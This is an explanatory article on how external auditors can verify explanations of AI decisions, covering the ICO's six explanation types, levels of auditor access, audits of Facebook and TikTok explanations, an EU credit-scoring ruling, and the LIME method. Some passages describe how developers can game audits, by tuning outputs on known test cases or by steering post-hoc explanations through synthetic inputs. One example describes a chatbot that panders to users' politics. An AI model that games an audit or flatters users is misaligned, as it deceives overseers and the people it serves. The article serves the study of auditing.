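# Which explanations of AI decisions an external auditor can verify

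## The six types of explanation and what it means to verify one

An explanation of an AI decision is an organisation's account of how a computer system reached a result or helped a person reach it. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, employers to sort job applicants, public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation, and social media companies to choose what each user sees. Some explanations give the reasons for a single outcome. Others describe the data behind the system, the people in charge of it, or the tests it passed before use. The person who receives an explanation can seldom check it, so checking falls to outsiders with more time, skill or legal power, such as researchers, regulators and audit firms. What they can verify depends on the type of explanation and on how much of the system the organisation lets them see.

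### Six types and one refused loan

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) sorts explanations into six types. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The government had asked them for a framework in 2018, following a review of the AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti.

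The guidance gives a loan as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person, and a refused loan can illustrate all six types. Suppose a lender turns down a woman's application after scoring it with a model, a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers. For each type, the table gives the question it answers, a sentence the lender might write to her, and a fact that would make the sentence false.

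| Type | Question it answers | The lender's sentence | A fact that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the system reach this result? | "We refused the loan because your debts are too high for your income." | The score stays the same when the debts change and nothing else does. |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and who can review a decision? | "A loan officer read your application before we refused it." | The refusal went out before any officer opened the file. |
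| Data | What data went into the decision, and into the model? | "We used your application form and your credit file, and nothing else." | The model also took in spending records that the lender had bought. |
| Fairness | Does the system treat people equitably? | "The model treats men and women with the same finances alike." | Of two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, the model accepts one and refuses the other. |
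| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust is the system? | "In our tests the model predicted correctly for 91 borrowers in 100 whether they would repay." | The test results show 84 correct predictions in 100. |
| Impact | What does the decision do to the person, and the system to society? | "Before we launched the model, we assessed how refusals would affect people on low incomes." | The lender began the assessment after the launch. |

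An auditor cannot verify a sentence if nobody can fill in the last column for it, as with "We take fairness seriously." Even a more definite claim of fairness needs a stated standard, because a model can have equal approval rates for men and women but unequal error rates, or the reverse. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the chapter of the guidance that defines the types, therefore tells organisations to be explicit about which formal definition of fairness they chose and why.

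An applicant may also learn very little from a true sentence. If 91 in 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone will be right 91% of the time. The ICO's chapter lists other measures that would reveal this flaw, including specificity, which here is the share of defaulters the model correctly identifies.

The same chapter divides every type into outcome-based explanations, which describe what happened in one decision, and process-based explanations, which describe how the organisation designed, governed and monitored the system. The lender's sentences about debts and the credit file are outcome-based, and those about accuracy and people on low incomes are process-based. The fairness sentence concerns the model in general. Its outcome-based counterpart would be "we would have refused a man with your finances too", and the ICO suggests that organisations test this with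 what-if cases. Responsibility fits the division badly. The ICO calls it strictly a matter of process, but the sentence about the loan officer describes how one step was carried out on one day, so an auditor has to check it as an event.

An auditor can often rerun a decision, but has to rely on files and people's memories to learn how a team spent months choosing its data and debating thresholds. Even a good process doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a lender may follow every recommended step and still wrongly refuse an applicant.

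### What the guidance was for

The two bodies wrote the guidance mainly to help organisations explain decisions to the people affected, and the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* says that it is not a statutory code. It lists "auditors or external reviewers" as one audience, alongside affected individuals and the staff who deal with them, and adds that each group may need a different level of detail. It also says that explanations should not normally reveal source code or trade secrets, and that organisations may withhold details such as the weight of each factor in a decision if they justify and document the omission. Without those weights, which an applicant may not need, an auditor probably cannot verify whether debts really drove the refusal.

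The web edition of *Explaining decisions made with AI* still includes the six types, but it carries a notice that the guidance is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. The Act loosened the rules on fully automated decisions. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation generally prohibited these decisions, with narrow exceptions, while Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced it on 5 February 2026, permit them with safeguards. The regulator, now called the Information Commission but still abbreviated to ICO, has also had a duty since May 2026 to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

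### Auditors and their access

An external auditor checks the claims of the developer that builds a system and the deployer that uses it, and is independent of both. The term covers researchers, regulators and court-appointed experts, as well as firms that an organisation hires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses it more narrowly, for an outsider whom the organisation hires, typically under a contract that sets the scope of the work. It calls regulators, journalists and non-profits third-party auditors. The lender in the example may have bought its model from another company, in which case an auditor needs to be independent of both companies.

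The argument that access decides what an audit is worth comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Three levels of access matter for checking explanations:

- Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the model. An auditor of the lender would send in applications and collect the decisions.
- Model access is the ability to inspect or run the model itself, including its code and its weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does with an input.
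- Records access is the ability to read logs, training data and internal documents, and to take testimony from staff.

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and they classify one item differently, counting source code as outside-the-box. They also describe an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which the auditor sees a few internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind an output.

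They argue against relying on queries because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none shows much less, because no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test in advance can also adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so an auditor may credit the model with good behaviour that a filter produces.

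To show what model access adds, Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, on as many topics as time allows. With model access, the auditor can also examine the values the model computes as it reads the conversation, and train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, even on topics the auditor didn't test. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

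Cen and Alur view queries more favorably. They argue that an auditor can definitively attribute the answer to a query to the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Queries also cost less, don't expose trade secrets, and allow auditors to use one standard test on many different models. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least query access, but they acknowledge that auditors can't learn from queries what developers intended or whether they follow good practice.

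Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate outcome-based from process-based explanations. Queries suit the outcome-based sentence about debts because it predicts what the system will do with an altered application. They are nearly useless for the process-based sentence about people on low incomes. Cen and Alur's point about attribution also holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same system that customers' applications do. An auditor who applies for a loan as an ordinary customer can be fairly sure of this, but one who uses a test account set up by the lender cannot.

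Developers worry that giving auditors access to models will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues propose arrangements that keep the weights on the developer's servers, such as a remote interface that runs the auditor's analyses or a secure room on the premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site.

An auditor needs either the organisation's consent or legal power to see its records. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the regulator new powers to require people to attend interviews and to make an organisation commission and pay for a report, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should see governance records and interview staff at the companies that build the most capable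 AI systems. They also propose AI Assurance Levels to show how much auditors take on trust.

### Four grades of finding

A sentence that an auditor has checked and not found false gets one of four grades. It is *verified* if the auditor has established it through their own test or through evidence the developer could not have shaped for the audit. It is *corroborated* if the auditor has found that it agrees with the developer's own records. It is *refutable only* if the auditor could have shown it to be false but has no way of showing it to be true. It is *asserted* if it rests on the developer's word alone. In the loan example, the lender's word and records are treated like a developer's.

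The sentence about debts can reach the top grade. The auditor resubmits the woman's application with lower debts and everything else unchanged, and the system approves it. The test verifies that her debts made the difference between refusal and approval. It does not show whether a longer employment history would also have led to approval, so it does not support reading "because" as "only because".

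An auditor with model access can measure the model's accuracy by running it on repayment records from an independent source. If it is right 91 times in 100, the auditor has verified that figure for those borrowers. A claim that the lender's own tests gave the same figure is about the past, and the lender's test report can only corroborate it.

Corroboration is also the likely result for the sentence about the loan officer. Suppose the lender's log shows that an officer opened the file at 10:02 and the refusal went out at 10:06. The log is consistent with the sentence, but the lender keeps the log, and an officer can open a file without reading it. A letter the applicant received that week, in which the officer asked about an entry on her form, would be much better evidence, because the lender could not have produced it with an audit in mind.

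With query access, the fairness sentence is refutable only, because one mismatched pair of applications disproves it but no number of matching pairs can prove it. Cen and Alur describe audits in terms of hypothesis testing, which has the same limit. The auditor presumes that the system complies and rejects that presumption only if the evidence would be surprising enough in a compliant system. Unsurprising evidence leaves the presumption in place but doesn't prove it.

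An auditor can support a weaker claim by sampling. If the auditor draws *n* pairs at random and every pair matches, the true share of mismatched pairs is below roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. If the sample resembles the lender's real applicants and the model did not change during the test, a thousand matching pairs therefore support the claim that the model treats men and women differently in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000, but not the claim that it never does.

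An auditor with access to the model may be able to give the fairness sentence a higher grade. Many credit models are simple scorecards that add up points for a short list of facts, which an auditor can read in full. If the list includes neither sex nor anything that reveals it, such as a first name or a title, then two applications that differ only in those details must score the same, and the auditor has verified the sentence. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way, and Casper and colleagues call scaling up such thorough analysis an open challenge. A grade therefore depends on the sentence, the model and the auditor's access, and is incomplete if reported without the access.

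The claim that the lender used "nothing else" besides the form and the credit file is like the fairness claim. An auditor with access to the lender's records might refute it by finding an invoice for spending data, but finding no invoice would not rule out that the lender used other data. If the lender withholds its assessment of people on low incomes as confidential, the sentence about that assessment is merely asserted, though it may still be true.

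These differences matter when someone uses an explanation to support a larger conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, and the argument is no stronger than the evidence for its essential claims.

### Documents: existence, accuracy and currency

*Part 2* of the guidance notes that, for most of the six types, an organisation can draw the information from its own governance decisions and documentation. An auditor of process-based explanations therefore spends much of the time reading documents. Suppose the lender does hand over its assessment of people on low incomes. The auditor can check whether the document exists, whether it is accurate, and whether it describes the system now in use, but confirming one does not confirm the others.

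The easiest thing to check about an explanation is that it exists, and checklists tend to cover only that. For example, on one checklist in the 2020 guidance, organisations confirm that their documentation provides an audit trail of the explanations they have given. A file written the week before the audit would be enough to satisfy this item.

To check accuracy, the auditor has to compare the document with outside evidence. If the assessment reports that the lender consulted three debt charities, the auditor can call them. If it reports a test, the auditor can ask for the data and repeat the test. Separate interviews with the people named on the assessment may show whether they did the work or only signed a finished text. Without such outside comparison, the document at best corroborates the lender's sentence.

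An accurate document may describe a model that is no longer in use. The lender may have assessed its model in January and retrained it on newer borrowers in March, in which case the assessment may correctly describe only the old version. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the leading AI companies, a sound audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. As a simple partial check, an auditor with model access can compute a digital fingerprint of the model in operation and compare it with the fingerprint of the model the lender assessed.

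To verify an outcome-based explanation, an auditor needs the model that made the decision. If a lender refused a woman's application in February, the auditor can't check the reasons by testing the March model, however carefully the lender has documented it. An auditor who sends in altered applications in June learns only what the June model would do with them. The check therefore depends on whether the lender kept a copy of the February model.

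## Reasons shown to users: Facebook's and TikTok's explanations tested from outside

An outsider can't keep a copy of the model behind a social media feed, and the platform may change that model at any time. Researchers have therefore checked platforms' explanations by buying ads or running automated accounts, so that they know at least part of what caused a result and can compare that with the reason the platform gives. This requires only query access, which any advertiser or account holder has.

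### Buying the ads

Facebook users can click on an ad to ask why they are seeing it. In 2018 the answer usually stated one reason as fact, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. It then added that there "may be other reasons", such as that Acer wanted to reach people of a certain age in a certain place.

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) tested whether Facebook's ad explanations were true. The researchers wrote a browser extension that recorded each ad and its explanation, and 35 of their co-workers and relatives installed it. The extension collected 26,173 ads, but other advertisers had placed nearly all of them, and the researchers could not know what targeting those advertisers had chosen. They therefore ran 135 ad campaigns of their own, aimed at the people who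 had the extension. Because they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a truthful explanation would contain.

To reach so few people, the researchers often targeted the city of about 150,000 people where most of the volunteers lived. For some campaigns they added the volunteers to lists of American voters or French phone numbers and uploaded those lists. In most campaigns they also bid €25 per thousand views, although Facebook suggested €7 or €8. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and together they produced 254 explanations, shown to 14 people.

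An advertiser on Facebook could choose an audience by attributes, such as an age range, an interest or a place on a customer list, and could combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Andreou and colleagues judged each explanation against the attributes the advertiser had chosen:

- An explanation is *correct* if the advertiser used every attribute in it, including the hedged ones.
- It is *incorrect* if it firmly states an attribute that the advertiser did not use.
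- It is *misleading* if the firm statements are all true but the advertiser did not use one of the hedged attributes.
- It is *complete* if it lists every attribute that the advertiser used and that Facebook had on record for that user. (This version applies to explanations that differ from user to user, as Facebook's did.)

Suppose an advertiser asks for people who like cooking and are engaged to be married, and does not choose a location. If Facebook tells a user that the advertiser wants people who like cooking and may want people who live in Paris, the explanation is incomplete because it omits the engagement, and misleading because it suggests a location the advertiser did not choose. Without the word "may", it would be incorrect. The word protects Facebook because a claim about what an advertiser may want is very hard to prove false, and the researchers needed a separate category to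 record this fault.

### One attribute at a time

The researchers used three attributes in 28 of their campaigns and two in another 51. Every volunteer they reached had all the attributes, yet Facebook never named more than one attribute.

Andreou and colleagues then tried to work out how Facebook chose which attribute to name in an explanation. In 23 campaigns they paired two attributes of the same type, and in all 52 explanations Facebook named the one that more people had. An ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with an explanation that named video games. When the types differed, Facebook seemed to prefer demographic facts, then interests, then the fact that the user was on an advertiser's list, and last of all behaviour. The researchers warned that an advertiser could hide a sensitive choice just by adding an attribute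 that almost everyone shares, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

Facebook also left exclusions out of its explanations in three campaigns where the researchers used NOT to exclude people with some attribute. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for discrimination, because excluded people never see the ad, and those who do see it can't learn who was excluded.

The misleading explanations concerned location. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, but Facebook told every user they reached that the advertiser might want people in a particular place, which was always where that user was. Andreou and colleagues guessed that Facebook filled in the place automatically, and they did not think it meant to deceive. They reported no explanations that were incorrect by their strict definition.

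### The Ad Preferences page and the auction

Three processes decide which ads a user sees. Facebook infers attributes about the user, an advertiser selects an audience by those attributes, and Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The button's explanations were about the advertiser's selection. A separate page, Ad Preferences, listed what Facebook had inferred and gave reasons for some of it. Andreou and colleagues called this a data explanation, meaning an account of what a platform has inferred about a user, whereas the ICO uses the term for an account of the data behind a decision.

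The extension copied this page every day. Facebook listed 247 attributes for the average volunteer, and about 4% of them changed from one day to the next. It gave reasons only for interests, and 97% of those reasons were vague. For instance, Facebook would say it had inferred an interest from a page the user had liked, but it wouldn't name the page.

The researchers compared the two sources and found 205 attributes that Facebook had mentioned in ad explanations but had never listed on the same user's page. This suggested that the page was incomplete but did not prove it, since an attribute might have appeared there for a few hours between two copies. They then bought ads aimed at attributes from data brokers, companies that compile personal information from sources such as loyalty cards and public records. For two of the six attributes they tried, an ad reached a volunteer with an explanation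 that named the broker. No broker attribute appeared on any volunteer's page, which confirmed that the page was incomplete. Brokers supplied 45% of the attributes that Facebook offered to advertisers in the United States, so the omission was large. A Facebook representative had earlier said that the company left these attributes out deliberately because it had not collected the data itself.

It was harder to test whether the stated reasons were true. The researchers opened a new account and used it only to like 22 pages about American politics and television. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed each one to a liked page. This result is consistent with truthful explanations, but it is weak evidence for them because Facebook had almost no other activity to cite.

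Andreou and colleagues could not examine the ad auction, whose result depends on rival advertisers' bids, which users are online and Facebook's matching algorithm, and they left it for future work. They had raised their own bids so that Facebook would deliver their ads, so the price was probably part of the reason their volunteers saw them. None of the kinds of explanation they catalogued mentions a price. An explanation could therefore be complete by their definition and still leave out why the ad beat the others. An auditor would probably need access to records to check an account of the auction.

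### What Facebook changed

In March 2018, about a month after Andreou and colleagues presented their results, Facebook announced that it would stop offering data brokers' attributes to advertisers (Fortune, 2018). This removed the hidden attributes rather than disclosing them. Advertisers could still upload their own lists.

Facebook changed the button the following year. *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (Thulasi, 2019) announced that users would see more of the interests and categories that had matched them with an ad, and where that information came from. Ad Preferences would also name the businesses that had uploaded lists with a user's details. According to Thulasi, the button had until then highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons". That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 campaigns, in which the button showed the more common attribute 52 times out of 52.

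Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a larger change in February 2023, when it added information on how a user's activity on and off its services may inform the machine learning models that choose ads. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, presented this as a response to privacy experts and policymakers. Meta had extended it to most of Instagram by April 2025. Three Meta employees, Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), explained in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* why the change was difficult. The models connect activity with ads in ways that people find unintuitive, the ad system chains several models together, and the explanation has to appear within a second or two.

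This kind of explanation is also harder to audit. In 2018 Facebook was describing a choice the advertiser had made, so a researcher who bought the ad knew what that choice was. The newer topics describe what Meta's own models did, which an advertiser doesn't know. An auditor could still refute a topic, for example by running an account with a known history and finding that Meta cites something the account never did. But if every topic fits the history, the auditor can't tell whether the models relied on those topics.

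Advertisers now make fewer of the choices, because Meta's Advantage+ tools let AI find the audience without detailed instructions. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads and their explanations from 201 users. One explanation they reproduce cites two interests, food and pizza, so the old limit of one interest no longer held. But 67% of the ads for local services and events came with only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Such an explanation may be correct, if the advertiser asked for nothing more, and still omit whatever led Meta to show a Chicago dentist's ad to people in Chicago. Castleman and Korolova suspected Advantage+ but could not confirm it, because they had not bought the ads.

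*A Year Under the DSA* (2026) covers 48,511 ad explanations from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and reports that they vary widely in precision and often leave out key targeting information.

### The account that never commented

Most of what TikTok's users watch comes from the For You page, a feed of short videos that TikTok selects for each person. The "Why this video?" option in the share menu gives a few reasons for a recommendation. According to Social Media Today, TikTok worded these cautiously too when the option launched, telling users that the reasons "may include" the ones listed.

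*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested TikTok's reasons for recommending videos with sockpuppets, which are automated accounts whose behavior the researchers program. Some accounts only received videos, while others also liked or shared them or followed their creators. The researchers then compared TikTok's reasons with what each account had done and with public information about the videos. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, although that account had never posted a comment. Some reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country, always appeared and had nothing to do with the individual.

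TikTok's reason contains two claims, that the user commented on similar videos and that TikTok recommended this one partly because of those comments. "May include" hedges only the second claim. The first is stated as fact, and it was false for this account. The second fails too, because the account had made no such comments.

If the account had commented on cooking videos, the same reason under another cooking video would have been true about the account's past activity. But the researchers would have learned little about why TikTok showed the video, because the account would also have watched the cooking videos, and TikTok might have relied on that alone. This method can therefore refute a claim about the cause but cannot confirm it. The Facebook audit could go further because its researchers were the advertiser. When Facebook told a volunteer that the advertiser wanted people interested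 in video games, they verified this from their own targeting choice, though they did not verify that the choice was enough to win the auction.

As with the matching pairs of loan applications, no number of true explanations proves that all of them are true. Disproving that claim "only requires one example", as Andreou and colleagues put it, so their small and unrepresentative group of volunteers did not weaken their main findings. A single user who saw one attribute when the advertiser had used three was enough to show that Facebook's explanations were not always complete.

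By contrast, the rule that Facebook picked the most common attribute is a general claim. If the 52 explanations had been a random sample, they would support the conclusion that exceptions made up less than about 6% of cases. But they came from 23 campaigns and a handful of people, and Andreou and colleagues said only that their results suggest the rule. Similarly, the 34% on TikTok proves that TikTok often gave that account false reasons, but it is not an estimate of how often real users receive them.

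### How quickly the findings expire

In early 2025 a Slovak team, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, tried to repeat earlier sockpuppet audits of TikTok, which mostly concerned what shapes the feed rather than what TikTok tells users about it. The work, reported in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), took about nine person-months. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, and the link to another's no longer worked. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the project, so the researchers had to keep rewriting their own program. It also banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. These difficulties apply to any audit that relies on automated accounts.

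Several of the old findings no longer held. In 2022, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman had reported that following a creator affected the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect. Judged by the videos' hashtags, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier study. TikTok had probably changed, but Mosnar's team had also corrected what they saw as flaws in the earlier designs, such as having an account watch the videos it was supposed to like for less time than the rest. Their conclusions also sometimes depended on the measure they used. An account's location made an enormous difference to its feed by a strict measure of similarity, but only a modest difference by a looser one.

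The researchers requested their bots' data under European data protection law, which entitles account holders to the data a company holds on them. The record of videos watched matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but most of the planted likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. A researcher may therefore believe that an account has liked a hundred cooking videos when the recommender has taken none of those likes into account. If TikTok then never cited likes, the researcher might wrongly accuse it of omitting a reason. The finding about comments doesn't have this weakness, because the account had made no comments that could have gone missing.

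That finding may still be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues used a measure of similarity from the 2024 audit but did not repeat its test of the explanations, so their work doesn't show whether TikTok has since corrected the false reasons. They argue for audits that run continuously and on several platforms at once. Regulators can't confirm that a platform has fixed a fault unless someone can repeat the test that found it, which also matters for the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

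### Testing a promised control

Platforms also tell users how to change what they see. A promise that pressing a button will reduce some kind of content is easier to test than a reason for a past recommendation, because the auditor can press the button and watch what happens. The difficulty is knowing what the platform would have shown if the auditor had not pressed it.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this for TikTok's "Not Interested" button by cloning accounts. They ran the mobile app on simulated phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok as an account watched some videos and skipped others. They then sent equivalent messages on behalf of new accounts to give them the same viewing history. To check the method, they compared the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for an original account that had watched cooking videos, four clones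 of it and three fresh accounts. The clones were due to receive about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than the fresh accounts.

With clones, the researchers could change one action and hold the account's history constant. Their first test used clones with a shared interest in cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history, so the researchers verified that the button worked for these accounts.

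Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, and in the other five there was no significant difference. Some of the accounts then started watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic came back in 11 experiments, meaning that TikTok showed significantly more of it than it showed to a matching account that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it came back in five. Users in earlier studies complained that the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results contradict this. The drop in unwanted videos may be real but smaller than users expected, and people like, share and follow things in ways that the simulated accounts did not.

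Meta makes a similar promise about ads, saying that a user who chooses to "See less" of a topic "won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova tested this with real people, asking a randomly chosen half of their participants to select the option for either parenting or weight control. They concluded that the option was ineffective because the change in related ads did not differ significantly between the two halves. But among people who selected it for parenting, the share of related ads fell from 16% to 14% over about two weeks, while it rose from 13% to 19% among the others. For weight control, the share rose in both groups, but less among those who had selected the option. The researchers had asked many participants to visit related advertisers' websites, which may explain the increases. With at most 22 ads per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect,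 so it neither confirms nor refutes Meta's promise.

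## Reasons for a refused loan: checking explanations from a confidential credit model

A person who applies for credit usually gets one decision and one explanation, from a company that treats its model as a trade secret, whereas an advertiser can buy a hundred ads and compare the explanations that Facebook attaches to them. The leading European case on credit explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. It began with a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

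### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment had rated her uncreditworthy. The assessment came from a credit agency now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

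The agency had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to reach it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more. CK challenged the council's decision before the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose.

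The expert asked for the personal data used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points). The expert also asked for a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

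The Vienna court had a particular reason to want the agency's account checked. The information CK had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the operator's decision was based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. CK could point to this contradiction to cast doubt on the agency's account without access to the model.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled CK to know. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice answered that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might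 be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the Vienna court finds that the unfavourable profile existed, the agency must also explain how it produced that profile.

A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court then had to settle CK's dispute in line with the ruling, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

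The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be true to meet the legal standard, but the Court did not give CK a way to check it. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to determine whether the explanation was accurate. In reply, the Court gave her a right to an intelligible explanation and a separate right to check that the personal data behind it were correct, so she may have to take the explanation itself on trust. The Court also did not expressly tell the authority to test the explanation when it weighs the interests. But an authority that holds the formula and CK's data can test it by recalculating her score, and the GDPR allows data protection authorities to demand any information they need for their work.

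Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for decisions that significantly affect a person and involve certain high-risk AI systems. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses by Agent Liability EU, the person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, in this case the lender, must provide the explanation, not the company that built the system.

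The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems like these as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, applicants probably can't use it against a lender before then.

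### How LIME finds its reasons

A lender with a simple scorecard can read the reasons for a refusal off the card. A complex credit model outputs only a score or a decision, so the lender has to run a second program afterwards to look for reasons. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. One of the best-known methods is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It produces a local explanation, a simple rule that is supposed to describe how a complex model behaves near one input.

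Suppose a model has refused a woman's application for a loan. LIME looks for the reasons in five steps:

1. It makes up several hundred applicants by slightly changing the numbers in her application, such as her income, debts and age.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the result, say 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.
3. It gives each made-up applicant a weight that shrinks with the distance *D* from the real application. The usual weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ is a setting that controls how fast the weight falls.
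4. It fits a linear formula to the results. If *zᵢ* is a made-up applicant, *πᵢ* its weight and *f*(*zᵢ*) the model's decision, LIME chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise the sum of *πᵢ*(*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w*·*zᵢ*)², plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes many of them to zero.
5. It reports the few features with the largest coefficients.

If debts have the largest coefficient and it is negative, the lender can write that her debts counted most against her. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on any model. But someone has to choose how many applicants to make up, how much they can differ from the real one, how fast the weights fall and how many features to report, and different choices can lead to different reasons.

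### Many explanations for one refusal

The best-known argument against such methods is based on this freedom of choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes it for cases where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. An engineer debugging a model wants to find out what it really does, but a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, perhaps as discriminatory. The bank therefore has an incentive to pick an explanation that gives her nothing to contest, and it doesn't have to lie, because there are usually several plausible ones.

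Bordt and colleagues showed this on standard public datasets. In one case, they applied four explanation methods to the same person's result from a model that predicts income from 12 features. SHAP, which compares the person with a reference population, gave a large role to the first feature. DiCE, which searches for changes that would reverse the result, gave the largest role to the ninth. SHAP's explanation also depends on the reference population. In a toy example with two groups, it attributed the same decision mostly to one feature when the researchers compared the person with her own group, and mostly to another when they compared her with everyone.

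A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as €10,000 more income. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual, with no principled way to choose among them.

A lender can also influence the explanation by choosing which model to use. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but SHAP could give different reasons even where they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. In another test, a classifier was trained on breast cancer data with random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. Its SHAP explanations were hard to tell from those of a version with 96% accuracy.

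A lender can also exploit the made-up applicants that LIME uses. Some of them will be unlike any real person, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The lender can change how its model treats these applicants, and so change the reasons LIME reports, without affecting any real decision.

Bordt and colleagues argue for the philosophical claim behind these results, that a complex model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect every part of it. Responsibility can be divided among features that act together in many ways, and none is mathematically the correct one. An auditor with the source code can check that the bank ran its chosen method properly, but can't show that it should have chosen a different one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions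 directly, for example by checking for unequal treatment of men and women. Where society is unwilling to give the bank this much discretion, they recommend banning complex models in favour of ones that people can read.

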